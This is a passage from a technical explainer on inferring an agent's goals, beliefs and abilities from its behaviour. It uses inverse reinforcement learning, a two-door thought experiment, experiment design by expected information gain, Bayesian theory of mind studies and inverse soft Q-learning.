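where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so β̂ is high. Someone who twists the gripper to level the cup will also shift its height a little. As a way of changing the height, that push is very wasteful, and if height is the only feature the robot knows about, β̂ is low. The robot learns less from a push the lower its β̂ is.

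To find out what counts as a low β̂, the researchers asked 12 people to correct particular features, then calculated β̂ with and without those features in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. The cup was too high in two tasks and tilted in the other two, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When the model included the feature, estimating β made no significant difference to the regret. When it did not, a robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one that used a fixed value. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour, but they did not rate its understanding of the task any higher, which makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson.

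The researchers also collected demonstrations from 12 people, and here the alarm made mistakes in both directions. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β, as intended. When they pursued an unlisted goal, keeping the cup away from their own bodies, β was low, also as intended. But when people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the body happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot confidently inferred that these people were protecting the laptop, so the alarm did not signal that their actual goal was unlisted.

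The opposite mistake appeared when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the list. The robot's formula for this goal favours lowering the cup to the table at once and then sliding it along, but most people lowered it gradually. These natural movements looked noisy under the robot's model. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, although all 12 together did.

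Adjusting the threshold for a low β cannot remove this confusion. Suppose one agent wants the apple but is so clumsy that it ends up at either door equally often, while another does not care about fruit and wants to alternate between the doors. Over 20 trials, both will open the left door about ten times, and the fitted β will be close to zero for both. In this example, β depends only on how often the agent opens the more valuable door, so it cannot be used to tell whether an agent is pursuing a listed goal badly or an unlisted goal well.

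The order of the choices distinguishes these two agents, because random choices would alternate perfectly through 20 trials only about once in half a million attempts. An observer who finds a low β should therefore look for patterns in the apparent noise. A pattern shows that the behaviour is not random, but it does not show that the model is missing a goal, because false beliefs also produce regular errors.

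Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still lists this as a problem for future work.

Later work at least narrows down where the trouble is. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

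exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the total value of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. βᵢ and θᵢ affect behaviour only through their product, so someone who does not care how close the cup comes to a laptop gives the same demonstrations as someone who does care but is too busy keeping the cup upright. The method identifies features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady the things they are controlling. The robot can use this to choose which feature to ask about, but not to determine whether the cause was indifference or inattention.

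Estimating β is still useful. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting it to human data gives better reward estimates than using a default value, even when people's errors are systematic, and that overestimating people's rationality can do serious harm. Modelling the actual error is better still. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming softmax noise leads to very poor estimates when the true cause is a bias such as short-sightedness. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to improve the estimates greatly, even when its assumed strength was wrong.

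To diagnose a poor fit, the observer can estimate β from tasks where the goal is known, for example because the experimenter assigned it, and then hold that value fixed in the puzzling case. The tasks should be about as difficult as the puzzling one, or the estimate will not carry over. With β fixed, adjusting it cannot hide a gap between the predictions and the behaviour.

### Step 3: list what each explanation predicts

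The observer can now list the remaining explanations and work out what each predicts if something changes. In the two-door example, three tests are easy to arrange. In all three, the experimenter fits a window to each door so that the agent can see the fruit.

- **Show:** the fruit stays where it is, with the apple on the right and the banana on the left.
- **Swap:** the experimenter moves the apple to the left and the banana to the right while the agent watches.
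- **Point:** the fruit is in its original place, but the agent only points to a door and the experimenter opens it.

The table gives the door that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Show | Swap | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goal: wants the banana | left | right | left |
| False state belief: thinks the apple is on the left | right | left | right |
| False dynamics belief: thinks its steering is reversed | left | right | right |
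| Capability limit: can seldom open the right door | left | left | right |

The windows correct the false belief about the state of the world, so the agent that held it takes the apple wherever it is. The agent that thinks its steering is reversed steers right to reach an apple on the left, so it opens the right door after the swap. Pointing requires neither steering nor strength, so only the agent that wants the banana points left.

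No pair of these tests chosen in advance separates all four explanations. Showing and swapping do not separate the missing goal from the reversed steering, showing and pointing do not separate the reversed steering from the stiff door, and swapping and pointing do not separate the stiff door from the false state belief.

Two tests are enough if the observer starts with the swap and chooses the second test based on the result. If the agent opens the right door, it either wants the banana or thinks its steering is reversed, and the observer can use pointing to tell which. If it opens the left door, it either had a false belief about the fruit or cannot open the right door. The observer can tell which by putting the fruit back and showing it to the agent.

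Real agents will not follow the table every time. If each prediction holds in 88% of trials, as in the original example, an observer who relies on a single trial will be wrong 12% of the time. Using the majority result of five trials reduces this to about 1.4%, provided the agent does not learn between trials.

The third test is also worth running when it takes little effort. Three tests with two possible results each can produce eight patterns, and the four explanations predict only four of them. An agent that likes the left door itself, whatever is behind it, will choose left in all three tests, which matches no row of the table. An observer who ran only the swap and the showing would wrongly conclude that this agent could not open the right door, a mistake the pointing test would reveal.

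### Step 4: choose the most informative test

With more explanations and more possible tests, the best choice is harder to see by inspection. The usual measure is expected information gain, the amount by which a test can be expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e)

The sum runs over the explanations e. The expected information gain of a test t is

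EIG(t) = H(now) − Σ P(o | t) × H(after o)

where the sum runs over the possible results o, and H(after o) is the entropy that remains once Bayes' rule has taken the result into account.

Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits. Whichever door the agent opens after the swap, two equally likely explanations remain, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the swap yields 1 bit of information. In the showing test, the agent has a one in four chance of opening the right door, which would leave only one explanation. Otherwise three remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits. Pointing also separates one explanation from the other three, so its expected gain is the same. If the predictions hold only 88% of the time, one trial yields an expected 0.47 bits for the swap and 0.37 bits for either of the other tests.

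The best test depends on what the observer already believes. Suppose the observer gives the false state belief a probability of 70% and each of the other explanations 10%. With reliable predictions, showing the fruit would then gain 0.88 bits of information, the swap 0.72 and pointing 0.47.

The best first test also depends on the question. The swap is a better first step than pointing towards a full diagnosis, but pointing is better if an observer only wants to know whether a goal is missing. If the four explanations are again equally likely, pointing answers that question completely and gains 0.81 bits about it, compared with 0.31 for the swap and 0.12 for showing.

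In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use expected information gain to choose questions for a person who has already given a robot some demonstrations. The robot asks which of two paths the person prefers, choosing the pair whose answer should be most informative about the reward. The standard method starts from the beliefs the robot formed from the demonstrations. If the person neglected some feature, the robot may be confidently wrong about it and will waste its early questions correcting the error. Their method keeps the robot's beliefs about features the person demonstrated carefully and starts afresh on those the person neglected. In simulations, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

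After an observer finds that their model fits the agent's behaviour poorly, their earlier posterior is a bad guide to which test to run next, because it depends on the model that failed.

#### Changing the environment

Sometimes the observer can change more of the environment than the position of the fruit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on that path. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls so that y is no longer on the way to x, and can then vary the distances to x and y to learn how much the agent likes y compared with x.

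Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs very few to measure how much an agent values each state. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment, until its choices show which states are best and worst. For every other state, it then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which gives that state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

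Most experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a method that could only add and remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze. Each round, it searches for the maze in which even the least informative response would rule out the most candidate rewards. This rule is more cautious than expected information gain, which averages over the responses. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error about any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error was more than 5.

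Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for when two environments are enough. They make the same assumptions as Cao and colleagues, who showed that one environment leaves the observer free to choose a number V(s) for every state. In two environments, the same reward has to explain both records, which gives one equation for every state and action:

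V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a | s) − ln π₁(a | s)]

The subscripts stand for the two environments. With n states, there are 2n unknown values of V. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward up to this constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. Apart from the unknowns, the left-hand side contains only the dynamics and the discount factors, so an experimenter can check the condition before observing the agent. All 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions had the required 35 independent equations.

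Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments determines the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the wind. A liking for north winds, for example, never affects what the agent does. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. In their windy grid, any reward that fitted the behaviour under four different wind patterns was enough to work out the best policy under any other pattern.

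A second environment also lets an observer with a misfit test the model. If rewards are unrestricted, some reward will always fit the behaviour in one environment. With 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour in two environments supplies 40 independent numbers, while a reward known up to a constant has only 29 to adjust. A single reward will therefore usually fail to fit both records unless the observer is also right about the agent's beliefs and planning. Amin and Singh, and Rolland and colleagues, assume that the agent understands each new environment and plans accordingly, which is not true of an agent that has not noticed a new wall. If no reward fits both records, the observer can stop searching for a better goal and look for an error of this kind, or for a goal that changed between environments.

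#### Changing the task

The observer can also keep the environment the same and change the agent's task, for example by asking it to fetch the banana while the fruit is still hidden. An agent that wanted the banana anyway opens the left door, and so does one that cannot open the right door. An agent that thinks the apple is on the left expects the banana on the right and goes there. An agent that thinks its steering is reversed also ends up at the right door, because it steers right to try to reach the left one.

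With equal priors, this test gives 1 bit of information, and it splits the four explanations into different pairs than the swap does. Together the two tests separate all four, and both can be chosen in advance. The request has to come before the swap because the windows would correct the false state belief. The agent must also understand the request and adopt the new goal.

### Step 5: check what the test changed

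A test separates the explanations only if it changes only what the observer thinks it changes. Suppose the experimenter shows the agent the fruit by opening both doors instead of fitting windows. This may also loosen the stiff door. If the agent then starts opening the right door, the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent had a false belief about the fruit.

The pointing test deliberately changes two things, since the agent can see the fruit and no longer has to reach or open the door. Together these changes remove the false state belief, the steering problem and the stiff door, so an agent that still chooses the banana probably wants it. This makes the test good at detecting a missing goal, but if the agent points right, the observer does not know which of the three obstacles mattered. Covering the windows makes the test more specific. The agent that thinks the apple is on the left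 and the agent that wants the banana then both point left, while the other two still point right.

Instructions are especially likely to change more than one of an agent's goals, beliefs and capabilities. An experimenter who says "the apple is behind the right door" may intend only to correct a belief, but a person may take it as a request for the apple. Someone who wanted the banana might then open the right door to be helpful, and the observer would wrongly conclude that they had held a false belief. The same ambiguity underlies disputes over what changing a prompt reveals about a language model.

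Robots' questions to people carry this risk too. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot tells the person it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. Merker and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention that separates indifference from inattention. If the person now keeps the cup away from the laptop, the robot concludes that they cared about the distance all along. But someone who had never thought about the laptop might start avoiding it because the question implies that they should.

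*Asking Smarter Questions* makes the stronger assumption that, after an explanation of this kind, the person's answer depends only on the features the robot named. The simulated people in Merker and colleagues' experiments behave exactly this way. In a user study, the explanations did help the robot recover the reward, but a real person may well choose a path for some other reason, and the robot would then attribute that preference to the wrong feature.

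A control question can help show whether the wording is creating the preference. The robot could say it is uncertain about the distance to a bowl that nobody has reason to avoid. If people start avoiding the bowl too, their response to the laptop question is weak evidence that they already cared about the laptop. In the two-door example, the experimenter can say where both pieces of fruit are, which hints less at a preferred answer than mentioning only the apple. The experimenter can then check separately that the belief has changed by asking the agent where the apple is or watching where it looks.

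The observer can also undo a change to see whether the old behaviour returns. This works for a stiff door, which the observer can loosen and then tighten, but not for information, because covering the windows does not make the agent forget what it saw. Tests that depend on the agent's ignorance therefore have to come first, or the observer needs another agent with the same mistaken belief.

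## Testing for false beliefs about the situation

To test whether a false belief explains a misfit, an observer has to predict what the agent would do while holding the belief and when it would give the belief up. These predictions require a model in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) develops such a model, called Bayesian theory of mind, and tests it with animations of a student looking for lunch.

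The student's campus has two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks sometimes visit, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, so at least one is always missing. In the main example, the Korean truck is in the near spot, visible from the student's office, and the Lebanese truck is in the far spot, behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although it does not appear in the scene.

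### From what the agent sees to what it does

The model represents the agent's belief about the state as a probability b(s) for each state s the agent thinks possible. In the example, the far spot may hold the Lebanese truck, hold the Mexican truck or be empty. The model then predicts behaviour by computing what the agent sees, how this changes its belief, and what it plans to do.

What the agent sees depends on where it stands. Baker and colleagues calculate the area in the student's line of sight at each step, and assume that the student notices everything in it. An observation o then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

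b′(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) / Σ P(o | s″) × b(s″)

P(o | s) is the probability of seeing o if the state is s, and the sum runs over all possible states s″. Until the student rounds the corner, nothing the student sees depends on what is in the far spot, so the student's belief about it stays the same. When the Lebanese truck comes into view, the probabilities of the other two states drop to zero.

The agent plans from its belief and chooses actions by the softmax rule. A full planner considers what the agent might see along the way and how it would respond. Averaging the value of each action over the possible states is not enough, because it treats the agent as if all its uncertainty will vanish after the next step, which gives it no reason to make a trip just to look.

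For example, suppose the Korean truck is 5 steps from the office, the corner is 10 steps beyond it, the far spot is another 5 steps on, and each step costs 1. A student who values Korean food at K gets K − 5 by going straight to the near truck. Suppose the student values Mexican food at M, gives the Mexican truck a probability p of being in the far spot, and will return to the Korean truck if it isn't there. Going to look is then worth

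p(M − 20) + (1 − p)(K − 25)

This is better than going straight to the Korean truck if p is greater than 20 / (M − K + 5). A student who values Mexican food 35 more than Korean will go only if the Mexican truck is more likely than not to be there. If the difference is 75, any chance above 25% is enough.

The observer reverses the planning to infer the initial belief b₀ and the reward function R together:

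P(b₀, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | b₀, R) × P(b₀) × P(R)

The observer doesn't have to guess the later beliefs separately, because they follow from b₀ and what the agent could see.

The trip round the building could come from a strong desire and a weak belief, or the reverse, so the observer infers a range of plausible pairs of desire and belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier paper on the model, gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library and finds it locked. Harold may have thought it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that he went in case it was open. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If Harold is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

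An agent's uncertainty can also make its preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, an observer can more easily learn which kind of mistake they consider worse if the decisions are more uncertain. A doctor's choice in a borderline case shows which mistake they consider worse, whereas a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis will prescribe the obvious treatment either way. Likewise, a student who goes straight to the Korean truck reveals little about the other two, while one who goes to look and comes back reveals an order of preference for all three.

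### The food-truck study

Baker and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations that varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the student's path. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had at first believed about the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenes. In the second experiment, 176 people saw 19 paths and had to infer the locations of three hidden food carts. They knew which food the student preferred, and that either of the two carts the student liked most might be closed.

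The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. The true-belief model assumes that the student knows where everything is. The no-cost model assumes that walking takes no effort. The motion model predicts people's ratings from how far the student moves towards each spot, using weights fitted to the ratings, and does not represent a mind. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

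| Model | Student's desires | Student's initial beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model, which assumes that the student knows where the trucks are, cannot explain the scenes where the student checks the far spot and then returns to the Korean truck. A student who liked the Lebanese truck best would have stayed at the far spot, where it was parked. One who liked the Korean truck best would not have gone round the building, and one who liked the Mexican truck best would have known that it had not come. No set of desires makes the journey sensible, so the model has to treat it as noise. The same happens when the far spot is empty and the student comes back. In that case, both the full model and the viewers infer that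 the student hoped for one of the missing trucks, but cannot tell which.

In other scenes, assuming true beliefs does little harm. If the student goes straight to the near truck, or checks the far spot and eats there, a student who knew everything could have done the same. The true-belief model therefore still predicts desires fairly well overall, and an observer could test it on many ordinary episodes without ever discovering the problem.

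Some of the other results are weaker than the table suggests. The motion model predicts beliefs about as well as the full model, although its predictions fall mostly into two clusters. The scenes also belong to only seven basic types, and the full model's success with desires comes from the differences between types. Once the researchers controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenes barely correlated with people's desire ratings (0.07) and correlated only modestly with their belief ratings (0.28).

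All these correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers, not how accurately it infers a real agent's beliefs and desires. The student was a triangle on a screen, following a path the researchers chose, so it had no beliefs or desires to infer. Baker and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that people may expect others to plan rationally when those others do not. The model would then reproduce the observers' mistakes too.

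A more recent study also found a large gap between the full and true-belief models. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) returned to the puzzle with keys hidden in boxes, but this time the player did not necessarily know what the boxes held. People rated statements such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". Their ratings correlated at 0.76 with the full model's scores and at 0.10 with the true-belief model's. The true-belief model is equivalent to the earlier model that reached 0.92 for beliefs when the player did know what was in the boxes. Assuming that the player knew the contents worked well when it was true, but that result could not show how badly the model would do when it wasn't.

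### Ignorance or preference

The food-truck viewers knew exactly what the student could see, but often an observer doesn't know this and has to infer both what the agent knows and what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended the approach to such cases. Its model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, so an agent can set out for one place and give in to temptation on the way.

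In one example, someone walks to a branch of a doughnut shop even though another is nearer. They may not know that the nearer branch is open, or they may prefer the farther one. Or they may have been heading for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation when they passed the doughnut shop.

These explanations fit the same walk but predict different choices later. If someone tells the walker that the nearer branch is open, a walker who didn't know this will go there next time. The other two will end up at the farther branch again. The observer can tell those two apart on a day when the farther branch is closed and the walker knows it. The walker who preferred that branch will probably settle for the nearer one, while the walker who usually gives in to temptation will get to the café.

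Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the original walk in their own words. The three leading explanations for both the people and the model were ignorance, preference and temptation, with temptation third. In another version, people rated temptation highest after learning that the walker knew the area and seeing the walker choose the café twice. Both pieces of information may have contributed, but the result suggests that people rely heavily on what they think an agent knows when they decide what it wants.

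A belief can also hide a preference completely. Suppose someone takes a long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. If they were confident that the shop was open, they probably took that route because they wanted noodles. If they thought it was closed, their liking for noodles had no effect on the route, so the route is no evidence of whether they like them. An observer who corrects a false belief may therefore have to revise their view of what the agent wants, and may find that the agent's past behaviour is no evidence of it.

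Evans and colleagues also judge their model by its agreement with people, and they say that finding an alternative to this standard is a priority. One alternative is to simulate agents with beliefs the researchers have chosen and check whether the method recovers those beliefs.

### Overlooking something in plain view

An agent can also be wrong about its situation because it fails to notice something it could easily have seen. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. The value of a picture C is

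value(C) = V(C) − |C|

V(C) is how well the driver would actually do by planning with C, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents the effort of keeping them in mind. The driver picks a picture C at the start of each run, with a probability proportional to exp(value(C) + bias(C)). The bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice certain kinds of object, such as ice. In economics, rational inattention is a related approach in which acquiring information carries a penalty. Rawat and Rust report that this approach can recover the penalty together with the reward.

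A driver who overlooks ice has a false belief about the situation, because they think that part of the road is clear. A driver who sees the ice but thinks the tyres will grip it well has a false belief about the effects of their actions, which requires different tests.

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know whether an observer who assumed full attention could explain this behaviour by attributing a different goal to the driver. They simulated a driver on a small grid who got 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slipped sideways with a probability of 0.4. The driver's bias was −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars, so the driver tended to notice cones and overlook ice.

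The researchers generated 100 runs and fitted a standard model to them. The model included the true rewards and the true effects of ice. Fitting could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor, the rate of completely random actions and β.

Even with this freedom, the fitted driver behaved differently from the original in 100 new runs. The original driver had visited the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver visited the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A comparison of likelihoods confirmed that the fit was poor.

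The likely reason is that a driver who overlooks ice does not plan for slipping, whereas the fitted driver expects to slip and goes onto the ice anyway for the bonus. Even with a bonus, a well-informed driver still takes precautions around ice.

This is consistent with the result of Cao and colleagues that some reward function will always fit the behaviour in one environment. Their result allows a separate reward for every action in every state, whereas Banerjee and colleagues allowed only two bonuses. Their result also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on its current state. But the simulated driver keeps the same beliefs about the road for a whole run, so what they do at the second patch can depend on what they overlooked at the first. No reward for the current position can reproduce that dependence.

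A changed goal can therefore produce the same behaviour as a limited view if the reward is flexible enough, the environment stays the same and the agent's view does not vary between runs. It usually cannot do so when the reward has to be simple or has to work in several environments. The observer can use this to distinguish the two explanations by placing a patch of ice a little way off the driver's route. A driver who likes ice will detour to reach it if the bonus is large enough, while one who overlooks ice will drive straight past.

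Banerjee and colleagues also tried to recover the biases themselves. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers on the grid, their estimates were good for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to notice one whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about that bias. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in scenes recorded on real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. In all these tests, however, the method was given the drivers' true rewards, and the drivers followed the same attention model that it assumed. The researchers have not yet tried it on human behaviour.

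### Beliefs that could explain anything

The main danger in explaining behaviour by false beliefs is that an observer who can choose the beliefs freely can explain any behaviour. In the two-door example, the agent opened the left door 17 times and the right door 3 times. An observer who insists that it wants the apple can say it thought the apple was on the left in the 17 trials and on the right in the other 3. The table compares this explanation with two ways of making the agent's beliefs part of the model. In all three cases the agent wants the apple and β is 2.

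| Assumption about beliefs | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The observer picks the best belief for each trial afterwards | −2.5 |
| The agent keeps one belief throughout, equally likely to be left or right | −9.2 |
| The agent forms a new belief in each trial, equally likely to be left or right | −13.9 |

Picking the beliefs afterwards gives a much better score than the −8.5 of the four repairs considered earlier, but any sequence of doors would get the same score, so the good fit is no evidence that the agent wants the apple. If the agent really formed a new belief at random in each trial, the observer would have to average over the possible beliefs, and the score would be the same as for random choice. Assuming that the agent keeps one belief gives a far better score than this. The model also requires that assumption, because the agent sees nothing during the trials that could change its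 belief.

The remedy is to make the agent's beliefs follow from what it could observe. Baker and colleagues (2011) tested a version of the food-truck model without this requirement, in which the student starts with some belief and never updates it. This version could explain why a student turned back only if the student's initial beliefs were very implausible. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model in the same analysis.

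The requirement rightly leaves some behaviour unexplained. In five of the original 78 scenes, the student went the long way round the building. No desire or belief about the trucks could justify this, because the other way was always shorter. These scenes account for most of the largest gaps between the model's predictions and people's ratings in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis leaves them out. An observer could still treat the student as rational by supposing that the student thought the short way was blocked, but would then need to explain how the student came to think so.

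Asking how a belief arose also produces new predictions. *Integrating Experience into Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Berke and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) describes a supermarket that changed its layout during the pandemic, where a friend sets off in the wrong direction for the vegetables. The friend has probably not been there since the change. If so, they will also be wrong about where the meat is, but they will find the bread, because the bakery has not moved. An observer can check these predictions, whereas a belief invented only to explain the first mistake would give the observer nothing else to check.

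The model allows only beliefs that some possible experience could have produced. In an experiment, 120 people watched videos in which objects moved between boxes and a character called Alice fell asleep at some point. After seeing which box Alice went to when she woke, people judged what she wanted, when she had fallen asleep and where she thought each object was. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.99, compared with 0.78 for an alternative that ignored how experience shapes beliefs.

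### Predicting when the misfit will end

If a false belief is causing the misfit, the misfit should end when the agent sees the truth. The student turns back just after the far parking spot comes into view, as the model predicts from the line of sight. If the student had turned back before reaching the corner, that would need another explanation.

An experimenter can also create a false belief to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on what it has seen. The classic example is the Sally-Anne test for children. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves the toy to a box. Children who understand false beliefs expect Sally to look in the basket. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes versions for artificial agents on a grid. In one, researchers train an agent to prefer a blue object, make the agent go somewhere else first, and swap the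 object's position during the detour.

For the two doors, the experimenter could let the agent see the fruit through the windows, cover the windows, and then swap the fruit in secret. In a second condition, the agent watches the swap. If it wants the apple and can open both doors easily, it should go to the apple's old position after the secret swap and to its new position after the swap it watched. An agent that prefers one door regardless of the fruit will choose that door both times. The fruit ends up in the same place in both conditions, which differ only in what the agent has seen.

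If the misfit continues after the truth is in view, the agent may not have noticed the truth. Baker and colleagues (2011) allow for this by giving the student a small chance of missing something visible, and a probability of 0.1 fitted their data best. With that probability, the chance of missing the same thing three times would be one in a thousand if each look were independent. But a driver with a bias against noticing ice may overlook it every time, so giving the agent more opportunities to look is not a reliable test.

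It is better to check separately whether the agent has noticed the relevant fact, for example by giving it another task that depends on that fact. With some artificial agents, researchers can also look for the belief in the system's internal activations. If the agent clearly knows the fact and still behaves as before, a false belief about the situation is not sustaining the misfit, though the agent may still be mistaken about what its actions will do.

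## Testing for false beliefs about what actions do

To test whether an agent is mistaken about what its actions do, the observer estimates the agent's internal dynamics model, which is what the agent expects each action to do, and compares it with the real dynamics. A record of what follows each action shows only the real dynamics. The observer has to infer the agent's expectations from its choices, because they can't be observed directly and affect only which actions it chooses.

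### What a choice shows about expected effects

Suppose the observer of the two doors can also see the steering. The agent knows where the fruit is, and it steers left in 17 of 20 trials. Let q be the probability it gives to its steering being reversed, and let A and B be the values of the apple on the right and the banana on the left. Then

value of steering left − value of steering right = (2q − 1) × (A − B)

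With β at 2, an agent that steers left 85% of the time must expect steering left to be worth about 0.87 more than steering right. If the observer knows that the apple is worth 1 more than the banana, q is 0.93, so the agent is fairly sure that its steering is reversed. If the banana is worth 1 more, q is 0.07, so the agent is nearly right about its steering. The choices determine only the product of the two brackets, so the observer can't infer anything about the belief without knowing something about the goal.

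### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues developed inverse soft Q-learning, a method for tasks with many steps. They record a person's actions in several tasks with known rewards, and assume that the person has the same internal dynamics model T in all of them. In task i, the person takes action a in state s with probability πᵢ(a | s), which follows the softmax rule with β set to 1.

The action values depend on T through the soft Bellman equation:

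Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = ln Σ exp Qᵢ(s, a)

This is the planner's formula from earlier, with V now defined as a smoothed version of the highest action value in a state, hence "soft".

The method searches for the action values and dynamics model T that make the recorded actions most probable while satisfying this equation in every state. The equation ensures that a chosen action can have a high value only because of the known reward or because of where the person expects the action to lead. Without it, any values that reproduced the actions would be acceptable, and the fit would provide no information about T.

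Enforcing the equation exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues penalise violations instead. Let δᵢ(s, a) be the left side of the soft Bellman equation minus the right side. A computer then adjusts the action values and T together to minimise

cost = −Σ ln πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The sum on the left covers the recorded actions, and the sum on the right covers every action in every state of every task. The constant ρ sets how heavily violations are penalised. If the states are continuous, as positions and speeds are, the method checks the equation only at a random sample of states. It also assumes that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

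The penalty is a soft constraint. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that soft constraints guarantee nothing about the dynamics they produce, and that searches of this kind can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. It therefore makes sense to try the method first on a simulated person with a known false belief.

In one such test, a simulated person used arrow keys to move a point to a target. The keys controlled acceleration, so the point kept drifting after each press. The person believed that the keys controlled velocity and that the point had no inertia, so they kept overshooting and either swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The method recovered both parts of the false belief.

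### Why one task is not enough

Even when the observer knows the rewards, a single task can give a degenerate answer. If a person is trying to reach the kitchen, the method can explain any button press by assuming they expected it to take them straight there. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy agent is similar, except that the observer justifies each action by inventing a reward rather than an expected result.

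More tasks make this harder. If the person presses the same button in the same place when heading for the garden, the button cannot take them straight to both destinations. The method has to find one set of expected effects that explains the person's actions for every target.

We can estimate how many tasks this might take by counting the unknowns. Reddy and colleagues used a grid of 49 squares with four actions, in which any square could be the target. An unrestricted dynamics model has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free parameters, while complete knowledge of the behaviour in one task gives 49 × 3 = 147 values. By this count, even all 49 tasks would not be enough, since they give only 7,203 values. The count is only a rough guide, because probabilities cannot be negative, which rules out many candidate models. In the experiment, the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks rose.

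The researchers also tried restricting the model with what they call an action-intent prior. It assumes that the person may confuse one action with another but expects only results that some action could really produce:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a*) × f(a* | s, a)

Here f(a* | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s means to achieve what action a* really does. In the grid, this reduces the 9,408 unknowns to 49 × 4 × 3 = 588, and four tasks could in principle determine them.

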